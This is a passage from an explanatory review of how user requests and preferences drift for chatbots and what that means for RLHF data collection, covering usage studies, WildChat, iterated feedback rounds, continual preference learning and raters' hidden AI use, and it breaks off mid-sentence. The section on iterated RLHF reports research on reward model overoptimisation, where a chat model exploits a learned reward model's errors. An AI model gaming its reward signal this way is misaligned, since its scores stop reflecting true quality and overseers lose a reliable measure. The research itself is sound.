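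The user base has continued to broaden. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that users with feminine names still made up a growing majority of those it could classify. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) finds that people over 35 sent a larger share of messages than a year earlier in nearly every country, with gains of more than ten percentage points in France and Czechia. Work requests have also become more varied. Across 74 countries, the ten most common work activities made up 56.0% of work messages in early 2025 and 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026.

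These figures are all shares, and a task's share can fall even as its use grows. In France, proofreading and revising documents fell from 24.4% of work messages to 17.1%, but Clubic's *Ce que les Français demandent vraiment à ChatGPT au travail* (2026) points out that the French may not be revising fewer documents with ChatGPT, because the number of users has kept growing. The share is the relevant quantity for choosing training prompts, but a falling share is poor evidence that anyone has lost interest in a task.

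### Copilot: steady individuals in a changing crowd

Unlike the ChatGPT study, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed individual users. They used logs from January to September 2024 from the English-language version of Microsoft Bing Copilot, a chatbot tied to Microsoft's search engine. To observe users from their first conversation, they dropped everyone who had been active in the first three months and assumed that most of the remaining users were new.

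From April to September, they drew two samples. One took about 1,000 conversations a day to represent users as a whole. The other contained every conversation from 11,905 people. It included about 250 people who had used Copilot on one day, about 250 who had used it on two days, and so on up to 50 or more, so that rare heavy users were well represented. A language model labelled the purpose of each conversation.

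The daily sample changed substantially in six months:

| Purpose of the conversation | First ten days | Last ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Information lookup (simple facts) | 62.4% | 49.2% |
| Information gathering (research for a task) | 12.7% | 19.2% |
| Text generation | 6.1% | 11.6% |
| Website navigation | 5.3% | 1.7% |

To see whether individuals had changed, Hicke and Tomlinson compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last. Sentence length, which they use as a measure of complexity, increased by 6–10%. The range of tasks and topics narrowed by roughly 10–30%, perhaps because people had stopped exploring and settled on what worked. People active on ten days or fewer showed no significant change in what they used chatbots for. Changes in the population were about three times as large as changes within individuals.

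Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. Heavy users wrote more complex messages and brought more programming and professional writing tasks. People who became heavy users already behaved differently in their earliest conversations, so practice didn't cause these differences. Hicke and Tomlinson also cite research on WildChat by Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, which found that people settle into their ways of phrasing requests within their first three to five conversations.

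If individual users barely changed, something else must explain the overall trend. Hicke and Tomlinson compared people active on one to four days according to when they had joined. Later arrivals differed from earlier ones in the same direction as the overall trend, so they conclude that new users drove the trend.

The design may exaggerate how different the newcomers were. The filter removed everyone active before April, so the daily sample starts with only newcomers, and heavy users accumulate in it over time. This shifts the average towards heavy users' habits even if each month's arrivals are alike. Comparing users by joining date reduces that problem but introduces another, because the records end too soon to identify some of the September joiners who would become heavy users. Most people use Copilot on only a few days, so the design probably accounts for only part of the trend.

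Averages could also hide individual change. If half the users switched from looking up facts to writing and the other half did the reverse, the average mix of requests would stay the same.

### Whom to sample next

| | Chatterji and colleagues | Hicke and Tomlinson |
|---|---|---|
| Product | ChatGPT consumer plans | Bing Copilot in English |
| Period | May 2024 to June 2025 | April to September 2024 |
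| Followed over time | Groups with the same sign-up period | Individuals |
| Weighting | People count in proportion to their messages | Users count equally within an activity group |
| Main measure of change | Share of messages unrelated to work | Purpose, topic and complexity |
| Main source of change | Existing groups of users | New users |

Both conclusions could be right. Someone who looks up tax rules for work and later looks up football results has moved from work to private use, but the Copilot study counts both requests as information lookup. The ChatGPT study also covers a period twice as long, during which the product gained features that gave existing users new things to ask for. It weights people by how many messages they send, so a minority who suddenly chat a lot in the evenings can shift the result for their whole group.

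The products may also differ. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time, whereas Copilot's users settled into a narrower range. The Copilot records are also two years old, and a chatbot attached to a search engine in 2024 probably drew fewer kinds of request than a current one.

If requests have changed because new users arrived, a developer can keep the prompts of established users and spend the budget on recent arrivals. If the same people now ask for different things, last year's prompts no longer represent even the people who wrote them, and the developer has to collect new prompts from everyone. If people have kept their habits but some now send more messages, the developer only needs to reweight the old prompts, which costs almost nothing.

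A developer could follow a fixed panel of existing users to see whether their habits change, and sample each month's newcomers to see whether they differ from earlier users. The developer would also record when each person joined and how active they are, and use overall traffic to decide how much weight each group should get.

Because some people use chatbots much more than others, it matters whether a developer samples messages or people. If one user in ten sends 20 messages a day and the rest send one, the heavy users write 69% of the messages. A random sample of messages would then mostly reflect a tenth of the users, while a random sample of people would give little weight to the users who write most of the messages. Chatterji and colleagues drew both kinds of sample for a subset of about 130,000 users. Developers can't tell from usage records alone whether the model should suit the average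 message or the average person, so they have to decide that themselves.

### Why WildChat is a poor sample of users

Few outside researchers can get company logs, so many use the WildChat dataset, as did the 2026 study of prompt drift described earlier. Its creators offered free access to OpenAI's models to users who agreed to share their conversations. The app was on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, so the people who found it probably already knew a lot about AI.

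Hicke and Tomlinson compared a later and larger release, WildChat-4.8M, with their Copilot data. Even among light users, programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, creative writing 21.6% and 3.5%, and travel 0.6% and 3.2%. They measured the difference with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For the purposes of conversations, WildChat's divergence was 0.34 from Copilot's light users and 0.26 from its heavy users. For topics, it was 0.28 and 0.19. WildChat therefore most resembles Copilot's heaviest users, though not very closely.

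Many of WildChat's conversations also seem to come from programs rather than people. Hicke and Tomlinson called a conversation *templated* if at least 100 conversations in the dataset began with exactly the same 500 characters. They found 774 templates, which account for 39% of the full dataset. The most common one, with about 200,000 copies, is an instruction to play a character in a video game's chat group. Most of this traffic arrived in bursts after September 2024, so they used only earlier conversations in their main analysis. Researchers who find that WildChat's conversations have become less diverse would need to rule out these bursts before attributing the change to the chatbot's influence on its users.

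Removing the templates had little effect on the trends before that date, and it doesn't correct the bias towards heavy users. Some of the trends are specific to WildChat. Between March 2023 and September 2024, information gathering fell from 22.7% to 11.3% of WildChat conversations, but it became more common on Copilot over the last six months of that period.

WildChat is also not well suited to following individuals. It identifies people only by a scrambled version of their internet address, which can change when someone switches networks and can cover several people who share a connection. After Hicke and Tomlinson removed the most suspicious addresses, 2.5 million conversations remained from 1.8 million addresses, an average of fewer than 1.4 per address. WildChat is still a rare public source of real, dated requests, but the proportions of different requests in it are a bad guide to what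 most people ask.

### Prompts written for an older model

The wording of a request can change while its purpose stays the same, and broad categories such as "text generation" don't show this. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2023 experiment that measured how much wording matters when a model improves. Participants tried to reproduce a target picture by writing prompts for an image generator. The researchers randomly assigned them to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote each prompt, and participants did not know which one they had. Each person had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, with an $8 bonus for the best fifth. The analysis covers 1,893 people.

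For each prompt, the researchers generated ten images and used a neural network to score their similarity to the target. They also ran the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3. Writing $Q(m,p)$ for the average similarity when model $m$ receives prompts $p$, the total gain splits into

$$\underbrace{Q(\text{new}, p_{\text{old}}) - Q(\text{old}, p_{\text{old}})}_{\text{better model: } 51\%} \;+\; \underbrace{Q(\text{new}, p_{\text{new}}) - Q(\text{new}, p_{\text{old}})}_{\text{changed prompts: } 49\%}$$

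DALL-E 3 showed only about half of its advantage over the older model when given prompts written for that model. Automatic prompt rewriting didn't replace people's own adjustments, and it reduced DALL-E 3's gain by 58%.

A developer who tests a new model on stored prompts measures only the gain from the model itself, and could therefore underestimate how well it will do once users have adapted their prompts. In the terms of performative prediction, the prompts belong to the induced distribution, because the model's release changes them. Jahani and colleagues attributed 49% of the improvement between models to changed prompts, but they studied a copying task with early image models and a cash incentive, so that share may not hold for chatbots.

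Jahani and colleagues' result may be consistent with the steady habits of Copilot's users. The researchers compared different people using different models and didn't follow anyone through an upgrade. Their participants also had a clear goal and saw the result of every attempt. In ordinary use, people may keep an old way of asking because it works well enough.

Some evidence suggests that users adapt outside the laboratory. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (2023) examined successive prompts to Midjourney, another image generator. As people revised their prompts, they used more "magic words", which add no content but seem to suit the model. The later prompts were also more predictable to a language model, but this is weaker evidence because they were longer, and predictability tends to rise with length.

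### A new request is not a new preference

All these records describe the requests, $\rho_t$, and provide little information about the judgments, $P_t$. Someone may ask the same question every week but come to prefer a shorter answer, and a count of topics would not show that change. Likewise, a developer who sees writing fall from 34% of messages to 21% cannot tell from this whether old judgments of answers to writing requests still hold.

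Usage logs reveal more about preferences when they include users' reactions, but those reactions are hard to interpret. Chatterji and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the user's next message after a chatbot's reply showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Satisfied reactions were about three times as common as dissatisfied ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. The ratio may have risen because the models improved or because users became easier to please.

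The mix of requests also affects the average ratio. The ratio was above seven for self-expression, such as small talk and personal reflection, but only 2.7 for technical help. A move from technical questions to small talk would therefore raise the average even if the answers and everyone's standards stayed the same.

To detect preference drift, a researcher has to show the same people the same pair of answers to the same request at two different times. This almost never happens in ordinary use, because people who repeat a question usually get a new answer.

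## Training experiments that compare old data with fresh data

Developers can see from usage records that people's requests have changed, but they also need to know how much this harms a model trained on the old ones. They can test this directly by training two otherwise identical models, one on older data and one on newer data, and comparing their answers to recent requests. Researchers have done this with real, dated requests, but to study how answers or preferences become outdated, they have mostly had to create the change themselves.

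### Old requests and unfamiliar users

In the study of WildChat prompts mentioned earlier, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (April 2026), Seegmiller and Preum used a method they call LENS. They took about 479,000 English conversations from WildChat, each with a different opening prompt, and kept only that prompt and the first answer from OpenAI's model. They sorted these pairs by date, user and place. They split the dates into 12 periods of equal size, which they call months, and the users into eight groups, based on when each user first appeared and how many prompts they sent a day. The places were nine cities and regions, including Tokyo, Paris and California.

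Each test compared two copies of the same base model. One copy learned to imitate the answers in a mismatched set, such as conversations from earlier months. The other copy, the *oracle*, learned from an equally large set that matched the test prompts in date, user group or place, but didn't contain them. Both copies then answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better answer or rated them a tie. Seegmiller and Preum trained three base models on each of 27 mismatched sets, producing 81 models, and tested them in 192 pairings of training and test data.

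They also measured how similar the training and test prompts were, using a score called MAUVE. It is close to 1 when two collections contain the same kinds of text in the same proportions, and close to 0 when they hardly overlap. Random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96 against each other.

| Training and test prompts differ in | Pairings | Similarity of prompts | Mismatched model lost | Won | Tied |
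|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

(Some passages of the paper give the loss rate for user groups as 88%.)

The paper's abstract reports a "73% average loss", the mean of the three loss rates. This means the mismatched models lost 73% of head-to-head comparisons on average. The figure doesn't measure how much worse their answers were, because a model whose answers were always very slightly worse would lose every comparison.

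In the time tests, the model with older data lost 44% of comparisons, only slightly more than the roughly 41% that two equally good models would each lose with the same rate of ties. Excluding ties, the model with more recent data won 54% of the time. That is a Bradley–Terry lead of about 0.2 points, compared with around 4 points for user groups and places.

In one example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on months 0 to 3 answered prompts from month 7. It lost 53% of comparisons against an oracle trained on months 0 to 7, tied 15% and won about 30%. With 100 prompts, that 53% has a margin of error of about 10 points. Loss rates tended to rise with the gap between training and test months, but any effect of that gap must be small in this data. For each base model, loss rates across the 64 pairings had a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is roughly what chance alone would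 produce in samples of 100.

The time tests also compared old and fresh data only mildly. The oracle's training data came from every month up to the test month, so in the example about half of it came from the same months as the older model's data, and only about an eighth came from month 7 itself. The tests therefore measure what a developer gains by adding recent months to the training data, rather than by training only on the newest prompts.

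The results for user groups are harder to explain. Prompts differed slightly less between groups than between dates, yet the loss rate was twice as high. A model trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California lost 77% of comparisons, even though the similarity score between the two places was 0.54, the same as the average for dates. A developer therefore can't assume that a drift score associated with little harm in one setting will mean little harm in another.

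Repetition may be part of the explanation. Seegmiller and Preum removed identical prompts, but near-copies could remain, and when they read a sample of prompts, they found several variations on one heavy user's template. An oracle trained on answers to near-copies of the test prompts has an advantage that has little to do with how well it models a group of users. Different OpenAI models may also have answered different groups, in which case the training answers differed as well as the prompts.

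The groups are approximate because Seegmiller and Preum could tell WildChat users apart only by their internet addresses. WildChat's users are also unusual. The judge was a language model, whose choices may not match those of the people who wrote the prompts.

It is also uncertain how far the results apply to commercial chatbots. The base models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and learned from only 5,000 or 10,000 conversations each, so the choice of conversations mattered a lot. A large chatbot has learned from far more varied data and might lose less. However, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did no better relative to its oracle than the 7-billion-parameter version.

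LENS provides evidence about prompt drift and new users, but not about preference drift, because the models imitated answers instead of learning from people's choices, and the same judge evaluated every test. In 30 pairs of prompts, the later requests appeared to be longer and to have more formatting instructions. But Seegmiller and Preum deliberately paired the most typical old prompts with the least familiar new ones, so those pairs exaggerate the change.

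### Collecting judgments in rounds

Even if requests stayed the same, a developer would still need new judgments as the model's answers changed. The usual solution is to collect them in rounds:

1. The latest model writes two or more answers to each prompt.
2. People choose between the answers.
3. The developer adds these choices to the earlier ones and retrains the reward model.
4. The developer retrains the main model against the new reward model, and uses it to write the answers for the next round.

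*RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide for developers of open models, calls this *online iterative RLHF*. "Online" means the answers come from the model being trained. The model doesn't have to learn continuously from live users, though some products update within hours.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, explains why the first reward model becomes less reliable as the main model improves. The reward model was trained on the starting model's answers, which are mostly poor, but later has to rank good answers against better ones.

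Anthropic described an early version of the cycle in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The team updated its reward models and chat models about once a week with fresh comparisons. It gave crowdworkers several versions of the chat model at once, from different rounds and points in training, to keep the answers varied.

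Crowdworkers preferred the resulting model to one trained on a fixed dataset. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that this might have been because the newer model had about 20% more data and better training settings, including a reward model that could process twice as much text at once. They therefore compared two further runs with equal amounts of data, and crowdworkers still preferred the model whose training data included fresh comparisons. This is good evidence that judgments of a better model's answers improve training more than the same number of judgments of a weaker model's answers, but it doesn't show that anyone's preferences had changed.

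Over the 14 weekly batches that Meta collected for Llama 2, raters were increasingly choosing between two good answers as the model improved. According to *Llama 2*, the share of pairs that raters called "negligibly better" or were unsure about rose dramatically, while the share with a "significantly better" answer fell.

Close choices contain less information. When one answer leads by two points on the Bradley–Terry scale, about seven comparisons are enough to distinguish people's preference from indifference at the usual 95% level. When the lead is 0.2 points, people prefer the leading answer only 55% of the time, and it takes nearly 400 comparisons. So fresh judgments tend to be more relevant than old ones but also noisier, and a developer may need more of them in each round to keep improving at the same rate.

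*RLHF Workflow* cites both projects as showing that collecting data in rounds significantly improves models. Anthropic compared equal-sized datasets, so its results support this more directly than Meta's records do. Meta's later batches were larger because it had hired more raters and the raters had become faster. Those batches also contained more long conversations. Llama 2's improvement over the rounds therefore reflects more data, different prompts and raters with more practice, as well as fresher answers.

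Shorter rounds keep the data closer to the current model, but they require more training. In the version described in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), each round resets both the reward model and the main model to their original settings and trains them on all the data so far. If a developer collects 1,600 batches of comparisons and starts a new round every 400, as in that paper's experiments, training has to process 400 + 800 + 1,200 + 1,600 = 4,000 batches. With a new round every 100 batches, the total is 13,600. The paper proposes to avoid this repeated training by adjusting both models slightly as new choices arrive.

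### Do repeated rounds stop overoptimisation?

New rounds might also reduce overoptimisation, because people get to judge the answers that exploited the last reward model's mistakes. But the next reward model will make different mistakes, and the main model may exploit those instead. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in a simulation where they could measure the true quality of every answer.

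The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. In each round, a 410-million-parameter chat model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the large reward model picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on these choices, then trained the chat model for 6,000 steps to raise its score from this small reward model. If that score rose while the large model's score fell, the chat model was overoptimising.

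The experiment was a severe test of the reward models because the penalty for moving away from the starting model was extremely weak. In the notation used earlier, $\lambda$ was 0.0001, so in an ideally trained model, scoring 0.001 points higher would multiply an answer's odds by about 22,000.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds and compared three choices that a developer has to make between them:

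| Choice | Options | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons train the reward model | Newest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; everything | Everything |
| Which reward model trains the chat model | Newest; average score of all; lowest score from any; average of their parameters | Little difference when the reward models were small |
| Where the chat model starts each round | Original version; last round's version; a blend | Original version |

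The researchers measured how far the chat model had moved from its starting point by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the starting and new versions give to the new version's answers. In the first round, the true score initially rose, but it fell below zero once the divergence exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, the chat model could move just as far and keep a positive true score as long as it had restarted from the original version, however the researchers had combined the comparisons.

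The clearest evidence that fresh data helped comes from training on only the newest round. The reward model trained this way had about as many comparisons in the fourth round as in the first, but only the first-round model collapsed. Keeping the comparisons from every round, which provided four times as many by the fourth round, gave a consistently higher true score. A sample from all rounds, no larger than a single round, did only slightly better than the newest round alone. Keeping old comparisons therefore seems to have helped mainly by increasing the amount of data.

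Continuing from the last round's chat model saves work, but it gave the worst results. After overoptimising, the model wrote less varied answers and didn't recover. Its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with new reward models. The blend, which averaged the parameters of the last round's starting and finishing versions, improved steadily but couldn't fix the runs that had gone most badly wrong.

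The most reliable method was therefore to keep every comparison, train a new reward model on all of them, and restart the chat model from its original version. This requires more training each round and discards what the chat model gained from earlier training. Some alternatives came closer to this method when the reward models were larger. With 160-million-parameter reward models, using the average or lowest score from all of them performed close to this method by the fourth round.

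Repeated rounds did not eliminate overoptimisation. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small gap between the learned score and the true one remained after the fourth. When Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distribution of scores, they found a problem partly hidden by the averages, as the disagreement grew again when the chat model moved far from its starting point. That disagreement matters because training steers the model towards the highest-scoring answers.

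The simulated rater's preferences never changed, so old comparisons never went out of date and were always safe to keep. Wolf and colleagues didn't test giving older comparisons less weight, which Son and colleagues do to account for changing tastes.

### Learning new preferences without losing old ones

Full retraining requires all the old data and the resources to train on it again. Privacy rules may require the developer to delete old data, and a developer who adapts someone else's model may never have had it. Continuing to train on new feedback alone takes less compute, but neural networks then tend to lose earlier skills, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*.

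Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *CPPO*, adapted a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), to decide answer by answer how much to learn and how much to preserve. For an answer $y$, training increases

$$a(y)\,L(y) - b(y)\,\big(\log \pi_{\text{new}}(y) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\big)^2$$

leaving out a technical term that PPO uses to estimate future rewards. $L$ is PPO's usual objective, which favours answers that score better than expected. The squared term penalises any change in the answer's probability, so doubling it and halving it both cost 0.48. The weights $a$ and $b$ depend on how likely the model is to write the answer and how well the answer scores:

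| Probability | Score | Weight on learning, $a$ | Weight on preserving, $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Raised | Raised |
| High | Low | Raised | Lowered |
| Low | High | Raised | Lowered |
| Low | Low | Lowered | Lowered |

"High" and "low" mean more than a set number of standard deviations above or below the average, and answers in between keep their normal weights. When an answer is likely but has a low score, the method gives more weight to changing that behavior and less to preserving it. An unlikely answer with a low score is mostly noise, so the method gives it little weight.

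Zhang, Lei and colleagues tested CPPO on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The model first learned from posts about relationships, then from posts on 28 other subjects, such as books and cooking, without access to the earlier data. A larger reward model, trained on all the comparisons, scored the results.

After both stages, CPPO's best version scored 3.21, ordinary PPO scored 2.61, and PPO retrained on the combined data scored 2.67. During the second stage, CPPO's score on relationship posts rose by 0.16, while ordinary PPO's fell by 0.08. But CPPO was already 0.55 points ahead after the first stage, before there was anything to forget. Much of its advantage therefore came from more stable training in general, as Zhang, Lei and colleagues also found in their tests on a single task.

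The automatic score was an imperfect substitute for human judgment, ranking summaries by CPPO and ChatGPT above those written by people. Human raters who compared summaries of 100 posts gave the human-written ones the highest average, 4.90, against 4.76 for ChatGPT, 4.73 for CPPO and 4.37 for PPO. CPPO's improvement over PPO was statistically significant ($p = 0.037$), but smaller than one might expect from the automatic scores.

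Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *COPR*, took a different approach, setting a limit on forgetting for each earlier task. COPR considers a set $Y$ of ranked answers to a prompt $x$ and calculates what share of the model's probability each one receives:

$$P_\theta(y \mid Y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in Y} \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}$$

COPR sets target shares by moderately shifting the previous model's shares towards the answers that people ranked higher. If the previous model was equally likely to write two answers, then with $\lambda = 1$ and a reward of the average size COPR assigns, the target is about 66% for the preferred answer and 34% for the other. DPO, by contrast, can always reduce its loss further by pushing the preferred answer's share closer to 100%.

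Training on a new task then solves

$$\min_\theta\ J_{\text{new}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\theta) \le d_i \ \text{ for every earlier task } i$$

where $J_{\text{new}}$ measures the mismatch between the model's shares and the targets for the new task, and $J_i$ does the same for stored examples from task $i$. The limit $d_i$ is the mismatch on those examples when the new task began, so the model should fit the old preferences no worse than before. A separate penalty weight for each old task grows while the model exceeds its limit and shrinks once it is back within it. COPR also trains the model to imitate the top-ranked answer, to keep its text fluent.

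In the test, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model learned three tasks in turn: answering questions helpfully and harmlessly, summarising Reddit posts, and continuing film reviews in a positive tone. Each task had its own automatic scorer, with scores from 0 to 1. COPR averaged 0.778 over the three tasks, compared with 0.758 for DPO with 5% of the old data mixed in and 0.742 for CPPO. Retraining on all the data averaged 0.786, but its lead over COPR is much smaller than its reported margins of error.

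The constraint accounted for much of COPR's performance. Without it, the average fell to 0.712, and replacing it with old examples mixed into the training data gave 0.752. COPR's text also stayed more varied, with about 66% of its two-word sequences distinct, compared with 42% for DPO and 69% in human writing. Variety matters for later rounds of feedback because people can't express much of a preference between two nearly identical answers.

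CPPO beat full retraining in its own paper but fell well short of it here. Zhang, Gui and colleagues attribute this to CPPO's reward model, which handles new topics within one task better than entirely new tasks. Developers choosing a method therefore have to consider what kind of change to expect. *LifeAlign* (2025) describes a more recent method that keeps a memory of earlier tasks, and reports better retention than existing methods. But this method too was designed for a sequence of domains and types of preference.

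### When researchers create the drift

The CPPO experiment used real human comparisons, but the drift was artificial. CPPO's developers cite changing attitudes during the COVID-19 pandemic as motivation, but their experiment moves from relationship posts to posts on other subjects. COPR's experiment moves between tasks with different standards of quality. Neither experiment includes people who come to prefer a different answer to the same request. The old and new preferences concern different prompts, so a model can satisfy both.

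These methods weren't designed for users whose preferences truly change. If users once preferred long answers to a question and now prefer short ones, a constraint that preserves the old preference makes the model worse for current users. Retention scores would count successful adaptation as forgetting. A developer would first have to separate the old judgments that still hold from those that people have abandoned.

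*AIF-Gen*, by Mohammadzadeh, Chmura and colleagues, presents software that makes it possible to test these cases separately. The software generates artificial prompts, answers and preferences, and can change the prompts ($\rho_t$) alone, the preferences ($P_t$) alone, or both. The changes can be sudden, or gradual with a limit on their speed. The paper gives personalised tutoring as an example of where such drift might occur, because students' preferences change over time and as a result of earlier lessons. The researchers generated 18 datasets and checked their quality with a language model and human evaluators.

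They used the suite to test DPO, PPO and CPPO on a model with half a billion parameters. DPO partly adapted to changes in its training data but generalised poorly as preferences changed. CPPO generally scored higher than the others during training and adapted better when both the subject and the preferences changed. On held-out examples, however, its performance converged to PPO's.

These tests were hard partly because the suite deliberately makes the chosen and rejected answers similar. The model was also very small, and larger ones might generalise better. Still, CPPO lost its lead, which is a reason for caution about methods that have succeeded only on a change of topic. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues conclude that developers need to match the algorithm to the type of drift. The researchers set the type of drift themselves, but a developer with real users would first have to identify it.

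## Studies of paid raters: AI use, changing instructions and private chats

New judgments keep a model up to date with people's preferences only if people make those judgments themselves. Paid raters can now use chatbots to do much of their work, and raters paid per task earn more by finishing each task sooner. A developer could therefore buy a new dataset that partly records an existing chatbot's preferences.

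### AI use in writing tasks

The best measurements of AI use come from writing tasks, because the text itself offers clues. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West repeated a 2019 task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs (*Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They paid workers $1 to summarize a medical paper's abstract in about 100 words. The 2019 summaries predated ChatGPT, so people had certainly written them. The researchers generated 320 more with ChatGPT and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. It was 99% accurate on examples held back from training.

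They then applied the classifier to 46 new summaries from 44 workers. It rated 21 of them (46%) as more likely than not to be AI-written, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely. The study's headline estimate of 33–46% comes from these two results. With so few summaries, sampling error alone widens the range to 20–61%.

Keystroke records provided a check on the classifier. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human-written. Of the 13 summaries that involved pasting but copied little from the abstract, it labelled ten as AI-written. The workers had presumably pasted those from a chatbot.

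A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the same kind of task to workers on Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit participants. About a third of the first 168 workers appeared to use a language model. The researchers then randomly assigned 720 people to nine versions of the task. Some versions asked workers directly not to use language models, or indirectly, by asking for their own words. Some showed the abstract as an image or disabled copying and pasting. The classifier estimated these shares of AI-written summaries:

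| | No obstacle | Abstract as an image | Pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 4 to 7 points. A direct request combined with either obstacle cut AI use by a little over 40%, rounded to "about half" in the paper's abstract. But disabling pasting also removes one of the best signs researchers have of AI use.

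Asking workers afterwards whether they had used ChatGPT was unreliable. The researchers had strong evidence against 31 people, such as an impossibly fast finish or stray text from ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 of them admitted it.

The AI-written summaries were more alike than the human ones, scoring 46% against 27% on a measure of similarity, but they also kept more of the abstract's essential keywords (40% against 31%). A developer who just wants good summaries might not mind the similarity, but one who wants to know how people differ loses that information. Among the summaries classified as human, keyword retention was 6.2% lower when workers had received the direct request. The request may have led people who write weaker summaries to write their own instead of using a chatbot, which would lower retention in the human group without anyone writing worse.

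Those figures are now three years old. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026, mostly people in language technology and early in their careers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed some written by AI. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had. These figures count researchers who noticed any AI use, so they don't show what share of answers came from AI. Some researchers will have missed it, and those who worry about it were probably more likely to take part.

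The 44 suspected AI use mainly because of an AI-like writing style or unusually quick completion, and 28 mentioned each. Only five used automated detectors. Almost all had expected the problem, and 31 had taken precautions, usually a warning (21) or questions that check whether the worker is paying attention (19). Ten had disabled pasting. When they suspected AI use, 25 excluded the answers, 12 kept them with a label, and six treated them like any other answers. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

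Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Zhang et al. in which 34% of Prolific participants reported using language models for open-ended questions. In the 2023 experiment, 16% of workers who were neither asked to avoid ChatGPT nor hindered from using it admitted using it. The questions differed, so the higher figure is only weak evidence that use has grown, though it would be surprising if it hadn't.

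### When the job is to choose

When a rater only chooses between two answers, there is no writing style for a classifier to examine. A chatbot would save the rater little time on a quick choice between short answers, but it could save more on a careful comparison of two long technical answers, because the rater would otherwise have to read and check both.

The evidence that paid raters use AI to do their tasks comes mainly from journalists. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 people. Two said colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Mercor, a company that supplies such contractors, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. In Mint's *Job seekers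 find a new source of income*, a Mercor spokeswoman said that some contractors had been caught using AI to critique AI, and that workers must install time-tracking software.

None of these accounts gives a rate of AI use, and they don't separate its use in raters' choices from its use in their written comments. The detection methods probably catch it more often in comments. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, the people who check contractors' work aren't allowed to use AI detectors, which it describes as unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and unusually fast work. A rater who lets a chatbot choose, waits a while and then writes the comment unaided would pass most of these checks.

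Another contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. They doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters. For a single comparison, let $c$ be the share of choices that don't reflect a person's honest judgment:

$$P_{\text{recorded}} = (1-c)\,P_{\text{honest}} + c\,P_{\text{other}}$$

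In the earlier example of the launch-period chatbot, 62% of users prefer the terse answer. Suppose that 30% of the recorded choices come from raters who don't answer honestly. If those raters click at random, the terse answer still wins 58% of the time. If they always pick the answer they like less, and their tastes match everyone else's, it wins 55% of the time. But if they all copy the choices of a chatbot that picks the terse answer only 20% of the time, it wins 49% of the time, and the recorded majority favors the other answer.

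So the saboteur was partly right. Random clicking and sabotage mostly make preferences harder to detect, and saboteurs would have to make over half the choices to reverse the result. They still cost money, because if one choice in ten is sabotaged, a developer needs about 56% more comparisons to detect a slight preference. The same amount of AI use can do more damage because chatbots tend to err in the same direction, and collecting more labels doesn't correct that.

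When raters hide their use of AI, the developer pays human prices for AI judgments and can't weight them separately from human ones. A chatbot's choice isn't necessarily worse than a tired person's, and developers also use AI judges deliberately.

### Scoring raters without knowing the right answers

Preferences can't be checked against a correct answer, so a developer might check whether raters agree with one another. But raters who use the same chatbot will also agree closely. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring only the agreement that chatbot use doesn't account for.

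The developer first asks a language model to label some of the same questions, then groups the questions by the model's label $Z$. Within each group, the method compares a rater's label with another rater's label on the same question, and with that other rater's label on a different question. When there are two possible labels, the score is

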